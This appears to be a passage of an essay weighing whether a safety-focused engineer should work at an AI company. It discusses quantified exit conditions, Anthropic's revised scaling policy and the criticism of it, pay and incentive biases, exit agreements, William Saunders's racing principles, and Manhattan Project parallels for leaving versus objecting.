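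Nobody can observe *s* either, so she has to watch something related to it. Suppose her research matters only when managers act on her team's warnings, and she reached her figure of 10 in 10 million by assuming that they act on half of them. The threshold of 8 then corresponds to managers acting on 40 per cent. If the team gives ten warnings a year, she might decide to leave when managers act on fewer than four. Even if managers act on 50 per cent of warnings in the long run, there is a 17 per cent chance that they act on fewer than four in a given year and she leaves through bad luck. If they act on only 30 per cent in the long run, there is a 35 per cent chance that they act on four or more in a given year and she stays.

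A result just below the line should therefore prompt a careful review, not an automatic resignation. If managers ignored all ten warnings, she would have little reason to wait another year, because managers with a 40 per cent chance of acting on each warning would ignore all ten less than 1 per cent of the time.

The moral condition marks where her parliament's compromise fails. She should also check any drop in her credence in the duty view. If she finds that view less plausible after a year on a high salary, she should be able to name the argument that persuaded her.

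The duty delegates also accept the compromise only if the chance that the company ignores its limits is no more than 17.5 per cent. If she puts that chance at 5 per cent a year, it reaches 14 per cent after three years and 19 per cent after four, so the company's word might justify staying for three years but not for four. An exit condition helps, because the duty delegates lose much less if she moves to outside work as soon as the company breaks a limit. She then relies less on the company to keep its promises and more on herself to notice a breach and leave.

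### How much an employer's promise is worth

Anthropic's scaling policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the original 2023 version, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under a later version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

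In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it will wait until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival, the situation that worries many people most.

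Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself, since a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". The policy adds that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

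In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic was right to admit the change openly but broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Hubinger had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated what the conditions were, not that they would never change. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking a promise.

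Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic always had the right to change the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. He argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to choose rigid commitments well, and that a bad commitment can divert safety staff from more useful work.

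Anthropic may have been right to change the policy, but an employee who had joined because of the pledge to pause would have lost her reason for being there. She could have seen the risk in advance, since Carlsmith had already written that companies' freedom to revise such policies shows the limits of relying on them. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps to oversee the company. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

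A change may also be easy to miss. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, Anthropic had earlier dropped a promise to define certain warning tests for its next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current level. Its main version history didn't mention this, although a marked-up document linked from the same page showed it. The engineer should therefore compare the current limits on her work with her own dated copy at every review.

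A company that hasn't made a binding promise to slow down is still free to do so, so the engineer shouldn't rule it out. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would accept a long and costly pause, but he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it does. She can learn more from what a company does when caution is expensive than from its policy.

Some promises are useful because an employee can check them herself. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with most staff, accept anonymous complaints about breaches and let former employees raise safety concerns in public. She could ask any prospective employer for the same terms.

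### How a job can distort judgement

Karnofsky gives an inside account of how incentives can affect a company's view of its own risks. Under Anthropic's old policy, announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher danger thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down alone, which could have badly damaged its business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

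This is one person's testimony, and he was defending a change he had led. But his account makes his employer's past risk assessments look less reliable, so he also had some reason not to give it. An experiment that gave randomly chosen people a financial stake in the answer would be stronger evidence.

The engineer's exit conditions could have the same effect on her. If she has to leave when *s* falls below 8 in 10 million, she has a motive to estimate it at 9. Someone who overrates her own usefulness by a quarter would estimate a true value of 7 at almost 9 and stay in a job that was doing harm. A safer arrangement would be for a colleague on another team to count how many warnings managers act on, and for her outside reader to decide whether the condition has been met.

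Pay is the most obvious source of bias. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. The engineer could do this by living on what the outside role would pay. Shares that vest after a fixed period also give her a reason to delay leaving, because another payment may always be a few months away. She could promise in advance to donate any shares that vest after an exit condition is met. This would remove most of the selfish reason to delay, though she might then justify staying by the money it would raise for charity.

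Colleagues can change her views without pressuring her. Carlsmith's precaution was to stay in contact with people who hold a variety of views about AI. The engineer could also record the evidence whenever her risk estimate changes, and ask her outside reader whether it would have persuaded her before she joined. Other people could assess a reason such as an experiment that failed to find deception in a new model. But if her estimate fell because her colleagues seemed calm, she should probably change it back.

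Limits on what an employee can say publicly can prevent outsiders from correcting her. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He accepts that informal pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still restrict him. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

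This is the most specific of Carlsmith's exit conditions. He also says that he will admit his mistake and leave if he concludes that working at Anthropic is wrong, but he sets no date for deciding and names no result that would settle the question. The promise is sincere but hard to enforce, because it depends on his own judgement, which may have changed by then.

The terms for leaving matter as much as the terms for staying. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, says in *Principles for the AGI Race* that the agreements OpenAI used until May 2024 to silence departing employees put vested shares worth millions of dollars at risk. He realised that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop that person from warning the public or the government. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements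 against criticism, which Carlsmith says it has discontinued. The engineer should ask to see any exit agreement before she accepts the job.

The job may change gradually. Suppose that each quarter she loses a twentieth of her remaining research time to work on product launches, and *s* falls in proportion. It starts at 10 in 10 million, is still 8.1 after a year and falls below her threshold in the fifth quarter, to 7.7. No single change would seem worth resigning over. At each review she should compare her work with the job she accepted, not the one she had three months earlier.

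### Saunders's principles

Saunders distrusts decisions based only on which option seems likely to have the best results, because a person's picture of the world may be wrong and other people may have influenced it. He proposes eight principles meant to limit the damage in that case:

1. Seek as broad and legitimate an authority for the decision as possible.
2. Don't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
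3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep checking how close the race really is.
5. Weigh how bad it would be for a rival to win against the danger of racing.
6. Seriously try the alternatives to racing.
7. Don't give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

For the second principle, Saunders wants independent reviewers to check the case, and wants the benefits to be much larger than the harms. Benefits 1.1 times the harms wouldn't be enough, but 10 times might be, if the people deciding are confident that their estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. The ratio for the engineer's role is only 1.25, so her research would have to remove eight times as much of the risk as she assumed to reach 10.

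The principle probably should not apply to the engineer in full. Saunders wrote it for decisions such as whether to release a dangerous model, where holding back is normally the safer course. By her own figures, catastrophe becomes slightly more likely if she turns down the safety role and leaves the field, so refusing isn't clearly safe. The demand for a wide margin makes more sense on the duty view, which holds that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. But the two values of *s* she considered differ by a factor of 100, so a tenfold error is quite possible, and that gives even someone who cares only about results a good reason to treat the job as a trial.

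For the eighth principle, he lists warning signs, including managers who withhold information from an employee, isolate her from power, leave bad decisions uncorrected or never seriously consider alternatives. He thinks the safest default in that situation is to leave. This default is useful because an employee who sees several of the signs then needs a good reason to stay, rather than staying because it is easier to do nothing.

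### When the original reason no longer holds

During the Second World War, many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Hitler would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it became clear that Hitler would not. His reason for helping to build a bomb had gone, so he did not need to be persuaded that bombs were worse than he had thought.

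Saunders hopes that he would have done the same. Two of his principles come from this history: people in a race should write down in advance what would make them stop, and they should keep checking whether the race is real. He suspects that the Allies could have found out sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had helped warn President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

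Many people work at AI companies because they think someone more reckless will build superintelligence if they don't. An engineer who reasons this way can ask what would make that false. Her employer might gain a long enough lead to stop without being overtaken, its rivals might become just as careful, or governments might agree to an enforceable pause. She should write these down as exit conditions, because a company that no longer needs to race may find other reasons to carry on. Carlsmith warns against one such reason, wanting to be part of something historic.

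The comparison is limited because Germany's defeat clearly ended the Manhattan Project's first justification, whereas new AI companies can keep appearing. An engineer who waits for every reckless rival to disappear may never leave. Saunders's fifth principle helps because she could also leave if she decided that racing had become more dangerous than letting a rival win.

### Leaving or staying to object

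Other scientists stayed on the project and objected. Leo Szilárd's petition asked President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and give it a chance to accept them, before using the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. But Rotblat's departure didn't prevent the bombings either. There is little reason here to think either method works better, though only Rotblat stopped contributing to the weapon, which matters on the duty view.

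Employees can change a company's policy by objecting from inside. Saunders reports that an early draft of OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks left open whether the company would release a model it had rated "Critical", its highest level of danger. After he and several colleagues objected in a discussion of the draft, OpenAI committed not to release models at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the final decision, and Saunders says many or all of those who objected have since left.

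If the most concerned people leave first, each departure makes the next objection less likely to succeed. Suppose a committee of ten votes on whether to delay a risky release, and six members favour delay. Two of the six resign over an earlier decision, and the company replaces them with people who favour speed. The committee now votes six to four to go ahead. Both members might have been right to resign under their own exit conditions, which covered only their own work.

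So before leaving, the engineer should ask whether her presence could change any decisions. If her vote could delay a dangerous release, her *s* may be much higher than the average for her job. But this argument can also keep someone at a company indefinitely, because the worse things get, the more important each remaining objector seems. To guard against that, she can tell managers, for every serious objection, what she wants changed and by when. She would also agree with her outside reader that she will leave if the managers neither make the change nor give a good reason for refusing.

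Employees can also act together. A group could agree privately that they will all resign if the company takes a particular step, so that nobody has to leave alone and the company can't easily replace them one at a time. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned as chief executive. They were defending him rather than asking for more caution, but their success suggests that a company takes a collective threat seriously. Such a threat works best if managers know about it before they decide whether to take the step.
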